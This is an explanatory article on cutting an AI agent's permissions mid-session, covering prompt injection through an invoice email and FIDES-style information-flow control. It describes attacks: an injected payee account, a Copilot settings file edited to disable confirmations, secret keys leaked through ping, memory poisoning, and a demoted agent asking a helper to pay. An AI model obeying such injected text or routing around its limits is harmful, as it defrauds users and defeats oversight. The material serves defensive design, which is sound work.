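# Reducing an AI agent's permissions after suspicious events in a session

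## How an agent can lose permissions during a session

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a command shell or a payment service. A session is one continuous run of an agent. During a session, the model works from a single context, which is all the text it can read when it chooses its next action, and the agent holds a single set of permissions. Each permission allows the agent to take one kind of action, and software outside the model enforces it.

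In the simplest design, an agent keeps its starting permissions until the session ends. Several research prototypes and at least one coding agent in everyday use instead remove permissions during the session if the agent reads text from an untrusted source or shows signs that someone is manipulating it.

### The invoice task

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context and writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the context again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) places the permission decision at the tool call, because that is where the model's text begins to affect the world.

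Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent opens the supplier's email, checks the amount against an order file on the company's server, calls the payment tool with the amount and the account number, and emails the supplier a confirmation. The payment and the confirmation are consequential actions, meaning actions that change something outside the session or send data out.

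Suppose an attacker has hidden a line in the email that says to use a different account number. This is prompt injection, text placed in material the agent reads that makes it act on an attacker's instructions. The amount still matches the order file, so the check passes, and the agent pays the right sum to the wrong account and confirms it. Someone who looked only at which tools the agent called, and how often, would notice nothing odd, because the task required one payment of that amount.

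Prompt injection works because language models don't separate commands from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 text from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains that a database engine treats the two differently, so programmers can make sure that a customer's input never runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, which gives programmers no such distinction to use. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely, and advises designers to limit the damage. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, because an email that has no authority over the user's bank account can get the agent to use the user's authority.

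An attacker could change the account number without a hidden instruction. If the agent's plan is to pay whatever account the invoice names, the attacker could send an invoice with their own account in the payee field. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) judges an agent against a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The reference agent would pay the attacker's invoice too, so a model that never fell for an injection would still leave the task open to fraud. The reference agent would not follow an injected order to make an extra payment of £1,000, because no invoice would lead it to pay twice. A limit on the payment tool works whether a hidden instruction or a false payee field produced the call.

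### Permissions that depend on the session

With fixed permissions, somebody has to decide before the session starts whether the agent may pay. Allowing payment means the injection can succeed, but forbidding it prevents the agent from doing the job. Phones use roughly this system because an app does a known set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, points out that an agent has no such list because its user describes the task in ordinary language and may change it halfway. The paper therefore calls for privileges that adjust as the work goes on.

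A simple rule describes permissions that change:

Permissions at the next step = permissions granted at the start, limited to what the session's current state allows.

The agent's permissions at step t+1 are P(t+1) = P(0) ∩ A(t), where P(0) is the starting set and A(t) is the set of permissions that the session's state after step t allows. The invoice agent starts with four permissions: read email, read files, pay and send email. A contains all four until the agent opens the supplier's message. After that, a cautious designer might leave only the two reading permissions in A, so the agent could no longer pay or send email. The agent can never gain a permission it didn't start with. It regains a lost permission if A later includes it again, but if A can only shrink, the loss lasts for the rest of the session. If A never excludes anything, the agent's permissions stay fixed.

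The same author had already given a formal version of such a rule. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, models a monitor, the software that allows or refuses each tool call, as a set C of tools. A call goes through if its tool is in C. When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor subtracts a fixed list of tools from C. When a trusted input arrives, such as a message from the user, the monitor may add tools. (Here the formal version is looser than the rule above, since a trusted input can add a tool that the agent never had.)

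Dongol calls this removal of tools a fence and proves a theorem about it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. The theorem applies if the system removes every tool that an injection could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores those tools. Under these conditions, the reference agent, running the same task under the same monitor, could also produce any leak that the attacker can cause. The later paper extends the result from leaks to unwanted actions such as payments.

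The theorem assumes that a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, that each injected instruction produces at most one tool call, and that the model follows injections on a schedule set in advance. The proof does not cover agents whose model picks each call as it goes along, as in the simplest form of the loop above.

### Why the model cannot enforce the limit

A developer could try to restrict an agent through the model's instructions, for example by telling it to make no payments after reading a stranger's email. But the model would have both the developer's instruction and the attacker's in its context, and could follow either. David C calls for deterministic safeguards that don't involve a language model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, also describes instructions alone as a weak defence and recommends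 independent limits placed close to the system they protect.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes furthest in treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program that may be hostile. A reference monitor outside the model checks every action before it runs, and only an authorised user, administrator or developer can set the policy. Content from outside can never widen the agent's permissions. The design doesn't depend on the model resisting manipulation. That caution looks justified, because Nasr and colleagues, whose results Dongol cites, got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one.

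Enforcing a limit outside the model does not help if the agent can still change the settings that control it. GitHub Copilot's agent mode used to ask the user before running terminal commands, but not before editing files in the workspace. One of those files contained a setting that turned off all confirmations. Dongol recounts that an attacker could plant a comment in a source file instructing the agent to change that setting and then run a command. The editor now asks the user before the agent edits the workspace's settings files.

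The limit also has to cover every route to the same effect. Taking away an agent's email tool, for example, doesn't stop it from sending data out through a shell command. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown servers, but by mistake let `ping` run without it. A hidden instruction in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and pass them to `ping` as part of a server name. When the computer looked up that name, it sent the keys to the attacker's server.

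### Exposure and evidence

A trigger is an event or score that causes a reduction in the agent's permissions. The two kinds are exposure triggers, which fire when the agent reads untrusted content, whether or not the content looks hostile, and evidence triggers, which fire when something looks like an attack.

In the invoice task, an exposure trigger fires as soon as the agent opens the supplier's email, even if the supplier is honest. An evidence trigger might fire when a scanner flags the hidden line, or when the monitor refuses a call that the task gave no reason to make. David C says failed tool calls like this may reveal an attack in its early stages, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks. Among working systems, FIDES uses labels that record what the agent has read, OpenClaw PRISM adds up suspicious events into a session risk score, and Claude Code and ClawSentry treat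 blocked actions as evidence.

The argument for removing permissions when an agent is exposed to untrusted text is that nobody has to judge the content. David C warns against filters for known bad phrases because an attacker can keep rewording an attack. Rewording doesn't help against a monitor that checks only where text came from. The attacker would instead have to get text into a source that the designer wrongly trusts. Dongol's example is a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

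Exposure triggers often reduce an agent's permissions in sessions where no attack took place. An agent that handles mail from outside will set one off in practically every session. Evidence triggers leave permissions unchanged in most sessions without an attack, but they only protect against attacks that somebody or something recognises.

They also tend to come late. Dongol compares three agents that differ only in when they give up the tool for sending messages. One reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and then gives up the tool, so an injected call can send the secret before the tool is gone. Another gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret. An injected call can still run before the tool is gone and send any private data already in the agent's memory. Only the agent that gives up the tool before reading the email is safe against every injection in the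 model.

A trigger that fires only after the agent misbehaves cannot meet that standard. A scanner that inspects the email before it enters the context could, if it recognises the attack. Evidence is hard to gather in the invoice task because the attack needs only one bad call, the payment itself, and there may be no earlier suspicious calls to count.

### From a warning to ending the session

Once a trigger fires, the mildest response is to warn the model, for instance by adding a note that the email may contain hostile instructions. The agent keeps all its permissions, so legitimate tasks can continue as before, but the warning only helps if the model follows it. According to David C., Microsoft's researchers found that marking untrusted passages as data makes injection harder. In Dongol's worst-case analysis, where the attacker chooses how the model responds, the same technique provides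 no guarantee of protection.

A stronger response is to require approval, a form of deferral in which the agent hands the decision to a person or a more trusted system. How well this works depends largely on what exactly the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, a user called Alice approves a reply to an email, and the approval permits the next outgoing message whatever it contains. An injected instruction causes the agent to send Alice's private data first. This uses up the approval, so the monitor refuses Alice's own reply.

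If Alice approves the exact text instead, an injected message goes out only if it matches what she approved. (An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data equalled the reply.) For the invoice, the agent should ask the user to approve the exact sum and account number, since approving "a payment" would achieve little. Even then, the user must know the supplier's real account number or look it up.

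The next step is to remove some of the agent's tools. The invoice agent might lose the payment tool and outgoing email but keep the ability to read files, so it can still check the amount and leave the user a draft payment.

A monitor can also block new helper agents. Agents often hand parts of a task to helpers, and Surapani and colleagues note that these may have their own memory and credentials. An agent whose permissions have been reduced can easily get around the reduction by using a helper with a clean record and full permissions. For example, an agent that has lost the payment tool can ask the helper to pay. Blocking helpers prevents this, but it also slows down legitimate work that could run in parallel.

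The most severe response is to end the session, but even this may leave some access in place. OpenAI's guide treats stopping the work and revoking access as separate operations. Ending a task does not cancel a valid access token that the agent has already passed to another service, and work already under way may carry on after a credential is cancelled. The guide recommends revoking the narrowest authority affected, so that useful work can continue.

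### The "Narrow" operation

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a definition of a reduction in mid-run. The design puts a policy engine, the "reasoning plane", alongside the agent. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out its decisions using security systems that a company already has. The engine checks the agent at seven points in the loop:

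- when it forms a plan
- when it retrieves content
- when it selects a tool
- when it fills in the tool's arguments
- when the action takes effect
- when the result comes back
- when the system seals the audit record

At each point the engine can let the agent continue or interrupt it. Tallam lists six interruptions: pause, escalate to a higher authority such as a person, narrow, modify the action, defer until some condition holds, and roll back to an earlier state. To narrow, the engine removes one or more of the agent's current permissions and lets it continue. Every later check uses the smaller set.

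In Tallam's worked example, after an agent reads a finance document, the engine removes its ability to write to outside destinations for the rest of the session, and the identity system issues short-lived credentials to match. The send step needs no special rule because the agent already lacks the ability to send anything out. In another example, the reduction lasts for a single tool call. An agent with access to a whole mailbox is limited to one thread while it reads that thread.

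When an agent loses a permission, its helpers lose it too. An agent's effective permissions are only those held by everyone in its chain of delegation, from the user down, so an agent cannot pass on a permission it has lost.

Tallam also applies the architecture to a bank's customer-service agent, a case similar to the invoice task. After the agent reads an account, a session rule blocks it from changing a payee's details in a way that could redirect funds. Each transfer also needs explicit approval before it goes out, because nobody can quietly reverse an executed payment.

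This definition is precise, but the evidence for it is limited. Tallam tested only the policy engine, with a simulated agent and simulated enforcement. The engine computed the right permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, and an average decision took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds. It also chose Narrow when Tallam replayed an attack that reads a confidential file and then sends a message outside. These tests don't measure how many tasks a real agent would still finish. The design also depends on software that gives the engine access at all seven points. Tallam acknowledges that only the point where the action takes effect is available everywhere, and that few systems expose the agent's plan.

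### Guidance from the NCSC and Meta

David C's NCSC text repeats a rule of thumb that it credits to an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". David C calls the approach attractively simple and gives the example of a model processing email from random outsiders. Nobody would give those outsiders access to privileged tools, so the model shouldn't have access either while it processes their email.

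The text does not specify how the drop should happen or when it should end. A designer could follow it with fixed permissions, by never giving an email-reading agent privileged tools. If the rule is instead applied during a session, it is a severe exposure trigger. For example, after opening a supplier's email, the agent could not pay the supplier from the user's bank account, because the supplier has no right to make that payment itself.

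Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, starts from combinations of abilities. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's guidance allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

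An agent that needs all three in a single session, without resetting its context, should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that manages a user's inbox. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties stops the attack. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send new messages only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The invoice task needs all three properties because the agent reads outside mail, uses company files and a bank account, and sends money. Meta's rule therefore requires a person or another reliable check somewhere in the process.

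Meta's guidance is mostly about how to set an agent up, but it also allows an agent's permissions to change during a session. An agent may begin with A and C, browsing the internet without access to private data, and then make a one-way switch to B. After the switch, it can access internal systems and private data but can no longer communicate externally. Meta warns that the rule does not cover every risk, that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule is a poor fit for agents running in the background, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

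### Four questions for any reduction

Anyone who wants to reduce an agent's permissions during a session has to decide what triggers the reduction, which permissions it removes, and what restores them, and has to determine how many tasks will go unfinished as a result. It is easy to neglect how permissions are restored and how many tasks go unfinished.

Restoring an agent's lost permissions can undo the whole defence. Dongol models an agent that handles emails in a loop and gets its tools back at the start of each round. If the previous email is still in the context, the agent can still follow the injected instruction once its tools return, and it fails every security test in the paper. Starting a fresh session for each email fixes this, provided the model retains nothing from the untrusted content, including anything in a memory feature that carries over between sessions. Tallam's architecture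 has no separate operation for restoring permissions. A reduction made for one tool call ends with the call, and a rollback returns the agent to an earlier state with the permissions it held then.

A security proof does not measure how much useful work an agent can still do. A monitor that refuses every call is perfectly secure by Dongol's definition, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and gets nothing done either. Researchers therefore have to measure the task completion rate, the share of test tasks that the agent finishes correctly, separately. A common test bed is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking. CaMeL is a defence that keeps untrusted data from steering the program that runs the agent. Tallam cites a result in which an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without a defence.

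The loss can be much greater for a particular task. In an AgentDojo banking case, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. Removing the payment tool when the agent reads the bill stops the attack in Dongol's model, but it also stops the agent from paying the bill. Dongol's alternative leaves the tool in place but lets it pay only the user's known billers. An injection could still make the agent pay one of those billers twice. For the invoice task, a list of each supplier's account number would block payment to the changed account and allow payment of a genuine invoice from a known supplier, without removing any permission during the session.

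## Operating systems that demote a program after an untrusted read

Operating-system researchers worked out how to reduce a running program's permissions long before anyone built AI agents. The oldest full treatment is Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted a computer that many users could share, and its existing rules dealt with keeping secrets. Biba addressed sabotage, in which an untrusted program corrupts data that an important program relies on.

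### Biba's strict and low water-mark policies

Biba gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level, based on how much harm sabotage of the data would do or how far the authorities trust the program's user. In one of Biba's examples, many unimportant programs consult a database of interstate transport routes, but emergency logistics also depends on it. Any program may therefore read the database, but only a high-level program may change it.

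A ban on low-level programs writing to high-level data isn't enough. A high-level program could read a file that an attacker wrote and copy the false routes into the database itself. Biba's strict policy prevents this by refusing the read, so a program can read only data at its own level or above. The low water-mark policy allows the read and then lowers the program:

New level of the program = min(program's level, data's level).

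Both policies also forbid a program from changing data whose level is higher than the program's current level. In the notation of the previous section, each read of lower-level data shrinks A, the set of permissions that the session's state allows, and nothing enlarges A again.

Biba proves that under either policy, information can never travel from a low level to a higher one, however many programs pass it along. Under the low water-mark policy, this is because a program that has read some data is at most at the level of that data, and can then write only at its own level or below. The same is true of the next program in the chain, so the level never rises.

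A low-level program also can't call on a higher-level one. This closes the loophole in which a demoted agent asks a helper to pay.

The strict policy blocks a program from reading much of the system's data, but the program can carry on after a refused read. The low water-mark policy lets it read anything, but one untrusted read may leave it unable to write to files it needs. The MITRE report describes this as a program sabotaging its own processing, with "no recovery short of reinitializing the subject", which means restarting the program.

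Biba also describes a looser ring policy, which lets a program read anything and keep its level, and blocks only direct writes to higher levels. Each program then has to check its own input. An agent with fixed permissions similarly has to check its own input, but it does so with a language model that can't reliably tell data from instructions.

### LOMAC

Timothy Fraser built the low water-mark policy into Linux as LOMAC, first published in 2000. Few people had adopted earlier systems of this kind, which required administrators to configure them and users to change how they worked. Fraser (2001) explains in *LOMAC* that the aim was protection that ordinary users would hardly notice.

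LOMAC has only two levels. System programs, their libraries and the configuration files are high, while users' own files, downloads and the network are low. A high-level program drops to low the first time it reads a low file or receives anything from the network. After that, it can't change high-level files or send signals to high-level programs, even if it runs as root, the account that normally has every permission. The demotion is purely an exposure trigger, because LOMAC can't distinguish a program that has read harmless data from one that an attacker has taken over, so it demotes both.

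A program's level never goes back up. A new program starts at the level of the program that launched it, so only a program that has stayed at a high level can launch another high-level program.

Some programs can't do their jobs under this rule. The program that writes the system log has to take messages from low-level programs and put them in a high-level file. Another program has to change network settings on instructions from a remote server. LOMAC has a short list of programs it never demotes, including these two and the one that lets administrators log in remotely. An attacker who took over a program on the list while it was running at the high level could damage the whole system.

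The list also includes `lup`, a tool that copies a low-level file, such as a downloaded update, into the high-level area. An administrator should inspect the file first. Copying a file this way is endorsement, a decision by a person or a trusted check to treat particular untrusted data as trusted. It raises the level of one file without changing any program's level.

Fraser measured how much LOMAC slowed a system down. Building the Linux kernel took 278 seconds with LOMAC and 270 without, a slowdown of 3.1%. The effect on a web server was too small to distinguish from noise. The slowdown reached 16.4% in tests that did little except launch programs or pass data between them.

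The evidence on compatibility is more limited. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on a colleague's workstation and forgot to mention it. The colleague, an experienced user, didn't notice for 11 days, but used the machine only lightly in that time. The text editor `emacs` and the compiler `gcc` didn't work at the high level, because they need temporary files and LOMAC treated all temporary files as low. An earlier version with three levels protected more of the users' files, but people had to run separate text editors for files at different levels. Fraser's later version has only two levels, so a compromised program can still destroy users' own files, because both the program and the files are low.

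### Demotion in FreeBSD

FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has a module called mac_lomac that applies the same policy with finer levels. According to its manual page, *MAC_LOMAC(4)*, levels are grades from 0 to 65,535, and a higher grade means greater integrity. Each program has a current grade and a range within which it may change that grade. When a program reads data with a grade lower than its own, its current grade and the top of its range both fall to the data's grade, so it can't simply raise itself again.

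In Watson's source code, *mac_lomac.c*, reading a file, running it or mapping it into memory can demote a program, but opening it can't. Bolshakov (2007), in *LoMAC module*, describes a test on FreeBSD 6.1 in which a program opened a low file, closed it and then opened a high file for writing. The system allowed this, and Bolshakov thought the module had failed, but the program had never read anything from the low file. When a program does read, the kernel (the core of the operating system) applies the lower grade before the read call returns. This matches the condition in Dongol's theorem that an agent must lose its tools no later than its first untrusted read.

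A demoted program may still have important files open. In mac_lomac, the kernel compares grades again at every write, so the program can't keep writing to those files just because it opened them before it was demoted. Mapped files are harder to control, because a program can change them through its own memory without asking the kernel to write. The 2001 version of LOMAC didn't prevent this. FreeBSD prevents it by withdrawing write access to the mapped file on demotion, a setting that is on by default in its *mac process* code.

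Revoking access may come too late for some purposes. In 2006, IBM programmers proposed SLIM, a Linux module that would demote programs and revoke their write access to open files. Cox (2006) objected on the Linux kernel mailing list that revocation often achieved little, because a program has many ways to get data out of a file once it has opened it. A similar problem arises when an agent has already passed an access token to another service.

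FreeBSD also lets a program start at a low grade with permission to raise it later. An administrator can attach an auxiliary grade to the program's file. When someone runs the program, the auxiliary grade becomes its current grade if that grade is within the program's range. The top of the range does not change.

Suppose a program starts at grade 10 with a range of 10 to 50. If it reads data of grade 10, it isn't demoted, because its current grade isn't higher than the data's, and it can later raise itself to 50. If it instead reads data of grade 5, its current grade and the top of its range both fall to 5, so it can no longer raise itself.

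When a program writes, FreeBSD compares the data's grade with the top of the program's range, not with its current grade. The program in the example could therefore read grade-10 data from a stranger and immediately write to a grade-50 file without first raising its own grade. An auxiliary grade works as a limited version of LOMAC's list of exceptions, and an administrator should give one only to a program that can safely handle the input it will read.

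### Self-revocation

A program that loses permissions because of its own read has revoked its own access. Researchers call this self-revocation. Take a program that updates a company's accounts:

1. The program starts at the high level and opens the accounts file, also high, for writing.
2. It writes the first half of the new entries.
3. It reads a downloaded price list, which is low, and the system lowers the program to match.
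4. It tries to write the remaining entries, and the system refuses because the accounts file is now above the program's level.

The refusal in step 4 is correct under the policy, since the price list might have corrupted the program. But the programmer probably never planned for it. *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems* (Sze, Mital and Sekar, 2014) points out that most programs can handle being refused when they try to open a file, but few are written to handle a failed write to a file that is already open. The program may crash, and even if it handles the error, it may leave the accounts file half-written.

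Fraser met the problem in early versions of LOMAC with two commands that are often used together, `ps` and `less`. `ps` lists the running programs and sends the list through a pipe, a channel between two programs, to `less`, which displays it. Fraser wrote in *LWM* (2000), a message to a developers' mailing list, that `ps` read some low-level system information, dropped to the low level and could no longer write to the high-level pipe. The user saw an empty display with no explanation.

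Fraser's remedy was to treat all the programs in one job as a single unit and demote them together. LOMAC then ignored the level of the pipes between them. Only the first job to use a pipe could keep using it, which prevented one job from passing bad data to another through the pipe, according to a page of Fraser's original paper reproduced in the UC Riverside course slides *Integrity* (2025). The remedy worked for commands that a user typed, but Fraser reports trouble with some scheduled jobs that used pipes differently. It also did not help the accounts program, which is a single program writing to a high-level file.

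### Refusing the read instead of the later write

Self-Revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD), a system by Sze, Mital and Sekar at Stony Brook University, makes the failure happen earlier. It normally allows demotion, as LOMAC does, but tracks which demotions would break something. If a program already has a high-level file open for writing, SRFD blocks it from opening a low-level file. In the accounts example, step 3 fails, and the program can finish writing the entries that don't depend on the price list.

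Secure Systems Lab's project page, *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, adds that the system follows the actual flow of information between programs instead of relying on jobs, so it can also handle sockets, the connections programs use to communicate with each other or over a network.

The drawback is that the program can't read the untrusted file when it needs to. If it needs the price list to calculate the remaining entries, the task still fails, though with a more familiar error and usually less damage. Reading the price list first doesn't help, because SRFD would allow that read and demote the program, and the system would then refuse to open the accounts file for writing. An ordinary program can't use low-level data to change a high-level file in any order of steps, because the policy exists to prevent that.

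Sze and colleagues report that SRFD works with existing applications and slows programs by "a few percentage points". They also describe it as the best possible combination of functionality and compatibility among policies that preserve integrity, but this doesn't guarantee that every task will finish.

Another way to avoid half-written files is to undo the work. Sze's (2016) doctoral dissertation also describes SwInst, which secures software installation and can commit or roll back changes. An agent could also roll back changes to files, but it usually can't take back an email or a payment.

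### The choice in the invoice task

Suppose the payment tool and the company's order file are rated high integrity and the supplier's email is rated low. Under the strict policy, the agent can't open the email, so it sees neither the hidden instruction nor the invoice. Under the low water-mark policy, the agent can read the invoice, but its own rating then drops to low and it can't pay. It can still compare the amount with the order file and report the result to the user, so this policy is more useful here.

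If the email arrived while the agent was halfway through a batch of payments, SRFD would refuse to open it until the agent had closed the batch, whereas plain demotion would leave some suppliers unpaid. Paying the new invoice under any of these policies requires someone to endorse the account number. The user could do this by checking the number and giving it to a fresh session that never reads the email.

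Designers of agents have used both of Biba's choices. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) applies the strict policy by splitting the agent between two models, and the privileged model never sees untrusted content. This is enough for tasks that the privileged model can plan without reading such content. The policy is harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because trusted and untrusted text appear side by side. Hiding the whole screen would be safe but would make the agent useless, so the design masks the background by default. A region stays hidden if it has no entry in the accessibility tree, the structured description of the screen that screen readers use. If untrusted text stays visible by mistake, an attacker's words can reach the privileged model and the guarantee fails.

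*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses the low water-mark policy. When a model reads untrusted data, its privilege drops to that of the data's source, much as in the rule of thumb that David C repeats. To avoid demoting the main agent, a helper can read the email and return a labelled result that the main agent handles without looking inside. The helper may still call tools, subject to the restrictions that follow from what it has read. (FIDES, the subject of the next section, also attaches labels to what an agent has read.)

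### The low water-mark rule in agent memory

An attack can outlast a demoted session if the agent keeps notes between sessions. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forged invoice that tells the agent to use a new bank account for all future payments. The agent summarises the invoice in its memory, and weeks later it treats the summary as its own note and pays the attacker.

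ClawMMU, a design from October 2026, gives each piece of memory a level of authority. Web pages and the results of tool calls get the lowest level, Evidence, which the model may read but can't use to justify an action. Messages from the user get the highest, Policy. Anything derived from several sources gets the lowest authority among them, a rule that Hu and colleagues identify as Biba's low water-mark. The model counts as an Evidence-level source, because injected text can influence whatever it writes. Its notes stay at Evidence until the owner approves them, directly or in advance.

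Biba considered lowering the level of data instead of programs but rejected the idea because it would reveal improper changes without preventing them. ClawMMU adds a check just before the agent acts. Before a payment, software outside the model traces the payee's account back to its source. If the account came from the invoice or a summary of it, the payment needs the owner's approval. The agent keeps the payment tool and can still pay an account the user supplied.

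Permissions that the owner grants in advance are closer to the original policy. For example, the owner might allow the agent to pay the rent every month. That permission applies only if no untrusted content has entered the context in which the agent proposes the payment. Otherwise the owner must approve the exact call, even if the payee and the amount are the usual ones.

Hu and colleagues have not yet implemented the design. They plan to run it against AgentDojo and other collections of attacks and to measure how often the owner would have to approve an action.

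## FIDES: permissions that depend on what the agent has read

FIDES applies low water-mark demotion to AI agents. Once an agent has read untrusted data, it can no longer take consequential actions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES is a form of information-flow control, a set of rules that label data, copy the labels to anything derived from it, and check them before an action.

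FIDES tracks the integrity of each piece of data, as LOMAC did, and also who may read it. It lets an agent work with untrusted text without reading it, so the agent can often keep its permissions longer.

### Labels and how they combine

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be public or secret, or the set of people who may read the data.

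If the agent derives something from two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if x or y is untrusted, and only people who may read both x and y may read it:

Readers(x and y) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y).

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about adding the method to the company's products, gives an example. Alex asks an assistant to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written. Once the assistant has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are:

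{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The assistant therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex first. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant could send the reply. The labels here guard against the assistant mentioning the sales figures to the wrong person by mistake, with no attacker involved.

Each tool labels the data it returns. FIDES combines the labels of all the messages in the context into one label and gives that label to everything the model writes. This is cautious because nobody can work out exactly which messages influenced a model's answer. If the context contains forty trusted messages and one untrusted email, the model's next tool call is marked untrusted, and this mark is called taint.

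### Two rules for tool calls

Software outside the model checks the labels before it runs a tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

1. A consequential action may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
2. Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers, R must be a subset of S.

The second rule still lets an attacker use prompt injection to make the agent send an email, but only to people already allowed to read its contents. The first rule alone would let the agent send secrets to anyone as long as its context was trusted, on the assumption that the user intended it.

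Under the first rule, one untrusted message in the context removes every consequential action from A, the set of permissions that the session's state allows. This is purely an exposure trigger, because FIDES doesn't check whether the message is hostile. The context's label can only become stricter, so those actions stay unavailable for the rest of the session.

In the invoice task, an agent that follows both rules and reads everything directly has the same outcome as under the low water-mark policy. The supplier's email makes the agent's context untrusted, so it can still compare the amounts, but the software blocks both the payment and the confirmation email. If only the company's staff may read the order file, the second rule alone would block the email, because the agent has read that file and the email goes to the supplier.

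### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

The planner is the part of an agent that decides what to do next. FIDES can keep the planner's context trusted by storing untrusted data outside it. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. If adding a field wouldn't make the context's label stricter, FIDES adds it. Otherwise, FIDES stores the field in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the context. For example, the context might include an email's date, but only a name such as `#email_0.body` in place of the text.

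The planner can still use the name as an argument in a tool call, and the software fills in the contents just before the call runs. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the planner never needs to read them, so the decision to send them is trusted even though their text is not.

Summarizing the emails requires reading them, so FIDES gives this job to a second model that has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. The second model answers a question about the variable, and the software stores its answer in another untrusted variable. A hidden instruction could make this model write a false or empty summary, but it couldn't make the model send anything.

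Sometimes the planner can't choose the next step without inspecting a variable's contents. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The planner can inspect the emails, but its context then takes on their untrusted label, and it can no longer take consequential actions.

Another option is to ask the second model whether there is a meeting request and restrict its answer to yes or no. FIDES can record an answer's type in the answer's label. A policy may then allow a yes-or-no answer to affect a consequential action, since such an answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence. A choice among eight options would give three bits, and free text has no such limit. The attacker can still cause a false yes, so the agent might create a meeting that nobody wanted.

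With these tools, the invoice task could go as follows:

1. The agent opens the supplier's email. The text goes into a variable, and the context stays trusted.
2. The agent reads the order file, which is trusted, and finds an amount of £4,200.
3. It asks the second model whether the invoice is for £4,200 and inspects the yes-or-no answer.
4. It asks the second model for the account number, which goes into another variable.
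5. It calls the payment tool with £4,200 and the name of that variable.

Under the first rule as written, the software still refuses the payment because the account number came from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues used a looser version in their experiment, which checks the decision to make the call but ignores the arguments' labels. That version would allow the payment to whatever account number the second model returned. If the hidden line caused that model to return the attacker's account number, the agent would pay the attacker. It would pay only £4,200, and the hidden line couldn't trigger an extra payment.

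The experiment also had no exception for yes-or-no answers, so the agent would have lost its payment tool at step 3. It could have kept the tool only by skipping the comparison and paying the amount in the order file.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has tasks in four settings: office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. For the security test, they paired each task with every attack goal in the same setting, with 36 goals across the four settings. The attacker knows the agent's tools, and the data that the agent reads contains the attacker's instructions for using them. The planner ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers repeated the task-completion tests with o1, another 2024 OpenAI model, which reasons at length before it answers. They averaged results over five runs.

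AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. If at least one attack used a type of field, such as the body of an email, they marked every field of that type as untrusted. The labels therefore covered every place where the benchmark's attacks could appear. The experiment is a good test of whether the rules work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often developers would label their data correctly.

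Payments, bookings, deletions and password changes required a trusted decision. The rule for emails and chat messages was looser. After an untrusted read, the agent could still send a message if every recipient was allowed to read it and it contained no untrusted link. (Links matter because they can carry data to an attacker's server.)

With no rules on, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could inspect a hostile variable and carry on. Another 20 succeeded against a third agent, which at the start of the task discarded the tools it didn't expect to need. When Costa and colleagues switched the rules on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the ordinary agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the rules on, but the researchers excluded them after checking by hand. In the cases they excluded across all the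 agents, the software had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack had only changed some text.

The ordinary agent with rules was as secure as FIDES, so the benefit of hidden variables can only be in how many tasks the agent completes. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent finished when there was no attack.

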